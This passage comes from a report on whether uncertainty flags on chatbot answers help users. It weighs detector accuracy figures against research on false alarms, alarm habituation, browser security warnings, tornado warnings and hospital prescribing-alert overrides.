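| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 26 (15%) | 1 of 97 (1%) |
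| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 31 (32%) | 1 of 83 (1%) |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 10 of 32 (31%) | 12 of 91 (13%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 of 23 (61%) | 23 of 95 (24%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 21 of 99 (21%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27 of 32 (84%) | 20 of 91 (22%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol would have had only one false flag, but 22 of its 26 errors would have gone unflagged. A higher threshold might not help much. The answers at 90 or above had an average confidence of 98.4, and four in five were correct, so a small increase in the threshold could flag many correct answers.

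Gemini 3.1 Pro is an even clearer case. In the easier condition, its average confidence was 99.9 across 122 answers, 18 of them wrong. Nearly all of those answers must have had a confidence of exactly 100, so any threshold would flag either all of that group or none of it. Kumaran found the same problem with Gemma 4 31B, which gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers.

The models with more varied scores caught more errors but also produced many more false flags. If 5% of answers were wrong, about 12% of Fable 5's flags and 17% of Qwen3.8-Max's would mark real errors.

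These counts are rough. They come from only 41 different questions, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Some of the errors, both flagged and unflagged, were therefore probably correct answers. In the original scoring, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80, compared with about 50% in a provisional rescoring.

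### When there are too few errors to measure

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports a much better result for stated confidence. OpenAI models read descriptions of invented patients, decided whether each had Alzheimer-type dementia or cognitive problems caused by depression, and stated their confidence. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.919, which would mean a false-positive rate of about 13% at 80% recall.

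But GPT-5 was right in 94.4% of the 108 scored trials, so this AUROC is based on only six errors. Each patient description appeared in three versions of the prompt, so the six errors could have come from as few as two patients. GPT-5-nano made 31 errors, and its AUROC was only 0.644.

GPT-5.5 made no errors, so any flag on its answers would have been false. Its stated confidence still averaged only 79%. Its AUROC is undefined because calculating it requires both correct and wrong answers.

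The detailed results for GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model, show how a sensible-looking confidence score can still produce false flags. In nine trials where the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type dementia but some signs pointed to depression, the model got only four right, with an average confidence of 73%. In nine others where the evidence moderately favoured depression but some information was missing, it got all nine right, with an average confidence of 71%. A threshold that caught most of the errors in the first group would probably also flag many of the correct answers in the second.

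The model lowered its confidence by about five points when information was missing but hardly at all when the evidence conflicted, and most of its errors were in the conflicting cases. Missing information was a poor guide here to which answers were wrong, though it is a good reason for a doctor to be cautious.

### What probes detect

Armstrong and colleagues tested their probe on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a very small model, using science questions from the ARC-Challenge test. They scored all four options for each of 500 questions, not just the one the model would have chosen. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probability. At one threshold, it flags 57% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones. These rates come from bell curves that the researchers fitted to the scores, so they can't be used as another test of the conversion formula.

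The paper gives a precision of 85% at this threshold, but three quarters of the options in the test were wrong. If only 5% of answers were wrong, precision would be about 9%.

The probe doesn't carry over well between the many kinds of question a chatbot gets. Armstrong and colleagues also built a probe from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the pattern this probe used was almost unrelated to the one the science probe used. When they used the science probe to pick the best of five free-text answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%.

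Other studies have reported much higher AUROCs for probes. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets to find out how much of this success was real. Four of the datasets put both a correct answer and a made-up one in the prompt, so the researchers added a control that compares only the wording of the answers, without using the model. On one of these datasets, HaluEval, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98.

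Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval. When the model answered the questions itself, the AUROC fell to 0.62. By the formula, that drop would raise the false-positive rate at 80% recall from 5% to 66% and, at a 5% base rate, lower precision from 45% to 6%.

In the other two datasets, models wrote the answers freely. One is RAGTruth, where a model answers from retrieved documents and human experts mark the errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, which is close to guessing, but their main results include one method at 0.78.

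Probes did better on HaluBench, the other dataset of freely written answers. DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, both reached an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged about 0.88 across twelve models. An AUROC of 0.91 would mean a false-positive rate of about 15% at 80% recall. But the wording control is listed at 0.77 on this dataset, so part of the result may again come from how the answers are phrased. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored only 0.52 on RAGTruth.

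The methods that need no training did poorly on both datasets. With Llama 3.3 70B, token probability scored 0.52 and 0.56, and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54 on each. Token probability did better in Kumaran's tests, perhaps because each answer was a single letter. In a long answer, one wrong name or date barely changes an average over hundreds of tokens.

Repeated sampling can even make true answers look more doubtful than false ones. One method in *PARALLAX* measures how much the activations vary across ten answers, treating variation as a sign of doubt. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.27, far worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the model repeats popular myths consistently. A flag based on this method would tend to mark true answers instead of myths.

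The flaw in HaluEval doesn't affect every good result. In the tests by Freyer and colleagues, Sánchez and Nazzal, the models chose their own answers. Some prompts listed the possible answers, but none marked the correct one. Armstrong and colleagues' test is more likely to be affected, because the dataset supplied the wrong options and the probe may have responded to how they were written.

A signal can also have a high AUROC for predicting something other than errors. Kumaran and colleagues report 0.986 for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, but that probe predicted whether the model would accept its own answer when asked to check it. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, so predicting whether it will accept an answer is quite different from predicting whether the answer is wrong.

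Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions and found that the results depended on the task and the model. Stated confidence was especially variable. Access to a model's internals raised the best scores but didn't reliably improve the others.

A company can't use a paper's AUROC to predict the share of false flags its own users will see. It would have to measure recall and the false-positive rate on its own traffic, which is slow when errors are rare. At a 5% error rate, finding 100 wrong answers means checking about 2,000 answers. Even then, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

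## How people learn to discount a warning

In laboratory experiments since at least the 1980s, people have learned to discount alarms that are often false. They discount them much less when they can easily check whether an alarm is true. The learning also depends on finding out which alarms were false, which a chatbot user may never do.

### Early experiments on false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. When a threatened shock did not come, they reacted less to the next threat. Breznitz called this the false alarm effect. His book on these experiments, *Cry Wolf* (1984), has separate chapters on the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and attempts to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false.

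In the basic procedure, Breznitz gave three warnings over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any point before a shock was due. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. In a later experiment, Breznitz varied the time volunteers had to decide, to see whether false alarms could affect fear and protective behaviour separately.

A threatened shock is frightening, and people notice when it doesn't arrive. Later experiments used less frightening alarms that competed with other work for attention, which is closer to the situation of someone reading AI answers.

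Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when precision was high, mostly slowly when it was low, and with a mixture of fast and slow responses in between. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, fast responses predominated at a precision of 39% or more, and slow ones at 25%, the lowest level that Getty and colleagues tested.

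The slow responses may have been reasonable. Getty and colleagues concluded that people's strategies were "essentially optimal" given the bonuses and penalties. When three warnings in four are false, it can be better to finish the current task before responding.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found a behaviour that is harder to justify, called probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as are true. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched in this way, and the other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

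Probability matching is a poor strategy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25% of alarms are true, and someone responds to a random 25% of them. They will be right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), but would be right 75% of the time if they ignored every alarm. If missing a true alarm does much more harm than responding to a false one, responding to every alarm is best. Responding to a random 25% is always worse than one of these two strategies, unless both are equally good.

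Manzey and colleagues later found that an average can make people look more like probability matchers than they are. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. A red warning light came on when a container seemed faulty, and the students had to decide whether to rework the container or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic for points. They could not check the alarm.

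In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78. Many confidence signals for AI answers are no better. The researchers varied only how often containers were faulty, so the alarm's precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 10% to 90%. By Bayes' rule, about one container in 19 must have been faulty in the 10% group.

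By the second half of the experiment, the group with 10% precision responded to only about 16% of alarms, while the groups with 70% and 90% precision responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students in the groups at 50% precision and below, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. These differences were hidden in the group averages, which looked like probability matching, where people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. A company that tracked only the average response to its flags could also miss a large group of users who had stopped responding.

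### When ignoring a flag makes sense

Checking a flagged answer is worthwhile on average if

precision × loss avoided by finding an error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, always finds any error, and saves 15 minutes of later trouble when it finds one. Checking flagged answers then saves time on average only if the flags' precision is above 2/15, or about 13%. Below that, a user who wants to save time should ignore the flags, even though some of them are correct.

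The table applies this rule to the example detector from earlier, which catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers.

| Base rate of error | Precision | Average time saved by a check | Average gain after the 2-minute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 7.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 10% | 31% | 4.6 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 5% | 17% | 2.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 2% | 7.5% | 1.1 minutes | −0.9 minutes |

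The gain from checking this detector's flags reaches zero when 3.7% of answers are wrong. A strong model with web search seems likely to make major errors in 2% to 5% of its answers, so checking the flags is a close call. With a weaker detector (AUROC 0.8), if 5% of answers were wrong, only about 10% of flagged answers would be wrong, and the user would do better to ignore the flags.

If a check finds only 60% of the errors, the cutoff rises to 2/(0.6 × 15), or 22%. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours of work, the cutoff falls to about 0.3%, and a 2-minute check is worthwhile at any precision above that.

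But when an error wastes that much time, the user should also check the unflagged answers. At a base rate of 5%, about 1.3% of the example detector's unflagged answers are wrong, which is still well above 0.3%. The flag should change what the user does only if the cutoff is between 1.3% and 17%. If a check takes 2 minutes and always works, the cutoff falls in that range when an error wastes between about 12 minutes and two and a half hours. The user should check nothing if errors waste less time than that, and every answer if they waste more.

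This assumes that all flagged answers look equally doubtful to the user, which is rarely true. A historian can probably tell that one flagged date is right without looking it up, but may be suspicious of another. Using that knowledge to choose which flags to check is sensible, but it might look like probability matching to an observer because the historian would check only some of them.

### What changes when people can check

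In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants check each alarm. A check always revealed whether the container was faulty, but it took about eight seconds, during which participants couldn't do the arithmetic task.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false (10% precision), people checked most of them. Only two participants in the groups with 10% and 30% precision ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the experiment. People made the right decision after 98% of alarms at 10% precision, but after only 82% at 70% precision. The 70% group did worse because they trusted their more precise alarm and often acted without checking.

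These participants checked more than was worthwhile. At 10% precision, ignoring an alarm earned 1.6 points on average (2 points for being right, minus 2 for being wrong), while checking guaranteed 2 points, or 0.4 more. In the first experiment, people facing mostly false alarms had earned about 112 points from arithmetic in each 13-minute block, or roughly one point every seven seconds. By this rough estimate, the eight seconds spent on each check could have earned more than twice as many points from arithmetic as the check gained.

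Participants may have felt that missing a fault was worse than reworking a good container, although both mistakes counted equally in the scoring. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant could have encouraged this. People may also find it easier to accept a mistake made by following a warning than one made by ignoring it.

The third experiment nearly doubled the length of a check, to about 14 seconds. People checked slightly less often, but the overall pattern hardly changed, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms.

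A heavier workload made a bigger difference. In the fourth experiment, checks were short again, but 60 participants had a third task. The 12 participants at 10% precision ignored most of the alarms, and three of them ignored more than nine in ten. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

Someone using a chatbot can usually check a flagged answer, so the later experiments are more relevant than the first. They suggest that people may keep responding to flags that are mostly false if checking is quick and they aren't too busy. But looking up a claim often takes minutes instead of seconds, and may not settle whether it's true. The participants also worked for about an hour at most, with money at stake on every alarm. In the fourth experiment, which is probably the best guide to a busy office, the cry-wolf effect returned at a precision that many current confidence signals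 would have if 5% of answers were wrong.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts, compliance with its warnings and reliance on it when it gives none. In Meyer's experiment, people partly adjusted to how accurate the warnings were, but they kept responding to uninformative ones until the end. These were especially hard to ignore when they were integrated with the information people were judging. A flag within the text of an answer might be hard to ignore for the same reason.

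In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance (acting on a warning), and misses should reduce only reliance (trusting the absence of a warning). If people responded this way, users of a chatbot with many false flags would learn to ignore the flags but would not check unflagged answers more often.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One imperfect alarm's errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses.

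| Group | Alarms that were true | Silences that were correct | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alarm | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| False alarms only | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds |
| Misses only | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds |
| No alarm | – | – | 0.91 seconds (to the same failures) |

As the theory predicts, misses had no measurable effect on compliance. False alarms lowered it, but people mostly responded more slowly instead of ignoring the alarms. They still responded to 93% of true alarms and only 35% of false ones, so they were apparently checking the gauge before deciding. They took longer to respond than the group without an alarm.

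Dixon and colleagues found a surprising difference in tracking errors made before any alarm had sounded, when people who trusted the silence could have left the gauge alone. The average error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the misses group, compared with about 100 to 130 in the other two. The false-alarm group seemed to be watching the gauge when the alarm was silent, even though its silence was always correct. The researchers concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

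The researchers suggest several reasons. People notice false alarms more easily than misses, so they may decide that the whole system is unreliable. The extra alarms may also have distracted them. Or people may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, although the researchers point out that this didn't make people respond any faster.

It still seems plausible that people in the false-alarm group watched the gauge early because an alarm was almost certain, without distrusting the silence. They heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Users of a chatbot that flags one answer in five have much less reason to check answers in anticipation of a flag.

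Other results are mixed. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked people's eyes as they flew a simulated drone. False alarms made people slower to turn their attention to the system the alarm was about, while misses drew their attention away from a surveillance task. The researchers considered this consistent with Meyer's theory. But Dixon and colleagues later pointed out that frequent false alarms had also drawn people's attention away from their other tasks to the raw data, which only misses should do under the theory.

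Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance in any of their four experiments. In the first, people hardly ever intervened when the alarm was silent and silence was correct at least 86% of the time, whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the alarms were true. But the experiments were not designed to test this, because the researchers varied the share of true alarms by changing how often faults occurred, which also changed how often silence was wrong.

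People reacted strongly to misses when they could check. In the second experiment, they checked almost none of the silent containers when silence was correct 98% of the time, but about 40% when it was correct 93% of the time. With the extra workload of the fourth experiment, the same change raised checking only to about 9%.

There is little evidence that chatbot users who tire of false flags will compensate by checking unflagged answers more carefully. If they do become more suspicious in general, as the students in the tracking experiment may have, they will lose some of the time the flags were meant to save.

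### How accurate an aid has to be

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon tried to find the accuracy below which an imperfect aid does more harm than good. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they took 35 comparisons of people with and without an aid, drawn from 16 studies, and scored each by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse. A straight line through the scores crossed zero at an accuracy of 70%, with an interval of 63% to 77%.

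Rein and colleagues, who worked on air traffic software for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They left out seven of the 16 studies because the comparison with unaided people was missing or unclear, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect instead of only whether it was significant. The 34 comparisons from these 12 studies gave the line

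effect of the aid = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64

where the effect is in standard deviations. It is zero at an accuracy of 65%, but the interval runs from 39% to 72%.

Even that interval may make the cutoff look more certain than it is. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues say that without those two studies, they could not have calculated a cutoff.

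Across a small set of studies, there was no reliable relationship between an aid's precision (the share of its alerts that were true) and whether it helped. In one visual search study, only 23% of the alerts were true, yet people did much better with the aid than without it. In a flight simulation where 56% of the alerts were true, people did much worse with the aid. The people in the flight simulation had other tasks to do, while those in the search study did not, and this difference may matter more than precision. The relationship could also be real but too small to detect in so few studies.

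An accuracy of 65% or 70% is therefore a poor target for an uncertainty flag. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, accuracy counts every case where a warning was correctly withheld as a success. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and it never flagged anything, its flagging would be 95% accurate. The example detector is 80% accurate at every base rate, so it would pass both cutoffs even when 2% of answers are wrong and more than nine in ten of its flags are false. Rein and colleagues had this problem with their air traffic tool, which passed when they counted all the times it correctly gave no warning and failed when they counted none of them.

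There is little other evidence to fill the gap. Schuler and Yang searched 25 years of research for a meta-analysis of how precision affects people's willingness to follow an alarm without checking, and found only eight suitable records.

### Habituation to security warnings

Unlike learned discounting, habituation requires only repetition, so it can happen even when every warning is accurate. Some of the closest studies of habituation come from computer security, where users see the same few warnings repeatedly.

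*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. Most people obeyed these warnings, contrary to the common belief that everyone ignores them.

Browsers show certificate warnings when they can't confirm a website's identity. Firefox users clicked through a third of these warnings, and Chrome users clicked through 70%. Learned discounting may explain why people obeyed them less than malware warnings, since many certificate warnings are harmless and come from ordinary configuration mistakes. It doesn't easily explain the gap between the two browsers. One difference was that Firefox by default remembered the sites a user had accepted, while Chrome users could see the same warning each time they returned.

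Click-through rates don't show why someone clicked through a warning. The person may not have noticed it (habituation), may have learned that such warnings are usually false (learned discounting), or may have read it and had a good reason to trust the site.

In a 2015 study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues looked for habituation more directly by showing people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repeats. It fell much less when the warning changed its appearance each time. The warnings were only pictures, so people had no chance to learn that the warnings were false.

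A drop in brain activity doesn't prove that someone would ignore a real warning. A longer study by the same group, published in 2018, combined brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week with a three-week field experiment. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. In the field experiment, people installing apps on their own phones saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less and less over the three weeks, but the decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

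The field comparison between the two groups is the best evidence here that habituation affects behaviour. People in both groups could have learned that ignoring a warning usually had no bad consequences. Changing the warning's appearance helped even though it didn't change those consequences, so learned discounting alone can't explain the effect.

Habituation may be only one of many reasons people discount warnings in everyday browsing. In 2018, Reeder and colleagues reported a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, who explained their decisions just after seeing a real warning. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single problem, such as habituation, dominated.

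Uncertainty flags could cause more habituation than browser warnings do. A browser warning fills the screen and stops the user from continuing, but most people rarely see one. A small label shown below one in five answers is easy to overlook and could appear several times an hour.

### Weather warnings and the case against a cry-wolf effect

The idea that false alarms make people complacent has influenced public policy as well as design. The US National Weather Service said in 2010 that it was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make communities complacent, according to an article from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, *Crying Wolf*. *Crying Wolf* questions whether this "warning fatigue" is more than conventional wisdom.

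Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, summarise research for and against a cry-wolf effect. Among the supporting studies, Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false. Trainor and colleagues found in a telephone survey that the actual share of false warnings was related to how people responded. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought warnings were less accurate also trusted the weather agency less.

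Other researchers found little or no effect from false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn had participants use forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. The effect of false alarms was so small that the researchers saw no evidence that reducing them would significantly increase compliance. In an online survey, Lim and colleagues found no significant relationship between the actual share of false warnings and people's responses. People who thought more warnings were false even reported taking more protective action.

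A cry-wolf effect can also be modest. Jauernic and van den Broeke surveyed 640 students and found that the odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1% for each additional percentage point of warnings they believed to be false. If someone's estimate rose from 25% to 75%, their odds of sheltering would fall by about 40%, so a person who would have sheltered 70% of the time would do so about 59% of the time. In the chemical plant experiment without checks, a similar drop in precision took people from responding to nearly every alarm to ignoring many of them.

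Sawada and colleagues call it "still debatable" whether the effect exists. However, *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a UCL Warning Research Centre briefing for disaster planners, lists a high share of false alarms as a reason warnings prompt less action over time.

Both the positive and the negative findings have weaknesses. Areas with more false tornado warnings may differ in other ways, such as housing or how often tornadoes strike at night. Surveys mostly record what people say they would do. The road-treatment experiment avoids these problems, but its participants had to make a definite decision each time, and nothing in the summary suggests they were busy with other work.

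The stakes may also explain why, after false alarms, people keep responding to weather warnings more than to laboratory alarms. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour and can save a life, so it is worth doing even if most warnings are false. High stakes might likewise keep people checking flags on drug doses, but not flags on a film's release year.

### Why feedback matters

Trainor and colleagues also found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in an area did not predict what people there believed it to be. People differed widely in what they counted as a false alarm. If residents don't know how often their warnings are false, learned discounting seems unlikely to have caused the differences in their behaviour. They may have formed an impression that the survey question did not capture, or something else about those areas may have caused the differences.

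Laboratory participants can learn how reliable a warning is because they get feedback on their responses. Dixon and colleagues flashed the screen green or red after every trial to show whether the response was right. Manzey and colleagues gave participants 100 practice trials, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then showed them the exact number of true and false alarms. Most participants' own estimates were already close to the true figures after the practice trials.

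In a model of flood warnings by Sawada and colleagues, public trust rises after a correct warning, falls after a false alarm or a missed flood, and stays the same when there is neither a warning nor a flood. In one simulation, a run of false alarms over ten years lowered trust so much that a flood twelve years later did more damage, despite a correct warning, than in a version of the model that left out trust. When floods were frequent, trust was easier to maintain because there were more chances to regain it. The cry-wolf effect in this model depends on the assumption that everyone finds out whether each warning was right, which is reasonable for floods.

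Learned discounting is a less reasonable explanation for why people ignore a chatbot's uncertainty flags. A user who never checks flagged answers doesn't find out which flags were false, so false alarms can't be why they discount later ones. They may still ignore the flags from the start, or stop noticing them through habituation. Improving the flags' precision would make little difference to this user, who couldn't tell that it had improved.

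Conscientious users who check flags are therefore the most exposed to learned discounting. Some of them will give up too early because of bad luck. Suppose a user starts with a vague belief that half of all flags are true, as if they had seen two true flags and two false ones, and updates it after every check. With the 13% cutoff, they will stop checking if the first 12 flags are all false. The example detector has a precision of 17% at a 5% base rate, so this would happen to about one user in ten, even though checking would have been worthwhile on average. Once they stop, they no longer see any true flags that might change their minds.

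Users discover some errors without checking, as when a program crashes, but they may never notice others, such as a wrong date in an essay. Users who assume that a flagged answer was correct whenever nothing went wrong will therefore underestimate the flag's precision. If only half of the errors came to light, a flag with a precision of 17% would seem to have a precision of about 9%, and these users would wrongly conclude that flagged answers were not worth checking.

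## What clinical alerts show

Hospitals have logged millions of responses to warnings that usually don't require any action. Clinicians dismiss most prescribing alerts, often rightly. When hospitals remove the least useful alerts, clinicians are interrupted less, but there is little evidence that they pay more attention to the rest.

### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record and shows an alert if one of its rules applies. Topaz, Seger and colleagues, in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, describe the allergy rules at two large Boston hospitals. An alert appears if the patient has a recorded allergy to any of these:

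- the drug being ordered
- another drug in the same group, such as ciprofloxacin when the order is for levofloxacin
- a drug in a related group, such as penicillin when the order is for cephalexin

Only 12% of the alerts analysed were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. Three quarters were for another drug in the same group.

Many patients flagged by drug allergy alerts can take the drug safely. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, report that allergy lists are often out of date and sometimes include ordinary side effects. A basic system only checks whether the drug matches an entry on the list, while a more complex one can also use allergy tests or earlier doses the patient tolerated.

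*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the alerts clinicians saw at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. A window popped up when they tried to sign their orders, and they couldn't continue without responding. A single order could set off as many as 18 alerts, and warnings about allergies, duplicate drugs and drug interactions all appeared in the same font and colour. An interaction warning showed only the categories of the two drugs. Clinicians had to click "Details" to see which drugs they were and how serious the interaction was. They could accept the alert by clicking "Erase Order" or place the order anyway by clicking "Override".

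### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to Ancker and colleagues' paper on alert fatigue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, gives almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

Override rates at some hospitals are now above that range. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them.

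At the two Boston hospitals, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise could reflect growing fatigue or a change in the mix of alerts. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of alerts the first time they appeared and 89.7% of repeats. If those two rates had stayed constant, an increase in the share of repeats from about 48% to 83% would have produced the whole rise. That would be a big change, and Topaz and colleagues don't give the share for each year. Opioid alerts, which clinicians overrode more often than most, had also become more common at one of the hospitals since the 1990s.

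### Why an override rate doesn't measure fatigue

Suppose 10% of alerts call for a change to the order. A clinician who reads every alert and always decides correctly will override 90% of them. A clinician who dismisses every alert unread will override 100%, and 90% of those overrides will be correct. The two override rates differ by only ten percentage points, although the second clinician misses every alert that calls for a change.

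To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers usually have pharmacists or doctors check patients' charts against agreed criteria. Poly and colleagues report these ranges across studies:

| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
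| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are rough, since the review's own list of studies includes a figure of 12% for kidney alerts and none above 84% for interaction alerts. Still, most overrides of allergy alerts seem justified, whereas in some hospitals most overrides of kidney alerts are not, even though clinicians dismiss both types at high rates.

An alert can also have an effect even when a clinician overrides it. One of the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient. A doctor who orders the drug and adds a blood test has responded to the warning, but the log shows an override.

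*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction alert in eleven called for action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or flagged problems the doctor was already dealing with. That is a precision of about 9%, close to what a mediocre confidence signal (AUROC 0.8) would have if 5% of AI answers were wrong.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 drug interaction alerts, even though all were labelled "very severe". Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. About half of all the alerts were for two kinds of blood thinner prescribed together. Some alerts were false because the system looked for interactions over too long a period.

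A better sign of fatigue is an override rate that hardly changes with the alert's content. Clinicians in Boston did distinguish between some alerts. When a patient had a recorded allergy to the painkiller Percocet, they overrode 37% of alerts about Percocet but 98% of alerts about one form of hydromorphone, a different opioid. They responded less to the severity of the recorded reaction, overriding 84% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 87% of alerts about milder ones.

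In Alabama, override rates barely differed between types of alert. Clinicians overrode 98.7% of alerts for the same drug as the recorded allergen, 99.0% of alerts for another drug in its class, and 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often knew when a false alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. This suggests that many were dismissing alerts automatically, although the study can't show how many overrides were mistakes.

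Clinicians can also learn from colleagues to ignore alerts, even without experiencing false alarms themselves. PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

### Too many alerts, or the same ones too often?

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload and habituation, which they call desensitization.

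The researchers used records from a network of health centres in and around New York City, covering January 2010 to June 2013. The sample included 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners, who saw almost 100,000 patients. These clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug allergies and interactions and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

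The table compares clinicians above and below the median on three measures. The last column gives the effect on reminder acceptance after adjusting for other differences between clinicians.

| Measure | Acceptance below median | Acceptance above median | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% | 10% lower for each extra 5 percentage points |
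| Patient visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% | No clear effect |

Two extra reminders per visit would cut acceptance roughly in half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). For a quarter of the clinicians, at most 16.5% of reminders were repeats, and for another quarter, at least 35.1% were. An increase in repeats from 16.5% to 35.1% would lower acceptance by about a third.

Clinicians also accepted a smaller share of drug alerts when more of the alerts were repeats, but the effect was not statistically significant after adjustment. Nurse practitioners accepted only 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, so acceptance had little room to fall.

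Ancker and colleagues interpret the results for reminders as support for overload, but the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. A reminder to order a test is probably no longer needed once a clinician accepts it, but an ignored reminder may appear again at the next visit. Clinicians who ignore more reminders could therefore get more reminders per visit. Clinicians with sicker patients may also get more reminders and have less time for each.

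Repeats were only a stand-in for uninformative alerts. Lower acceptance of them could reflect overload, but clinicians may also have learned to discount the alerts or already made a decision. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 58.4% after accepting the first one.

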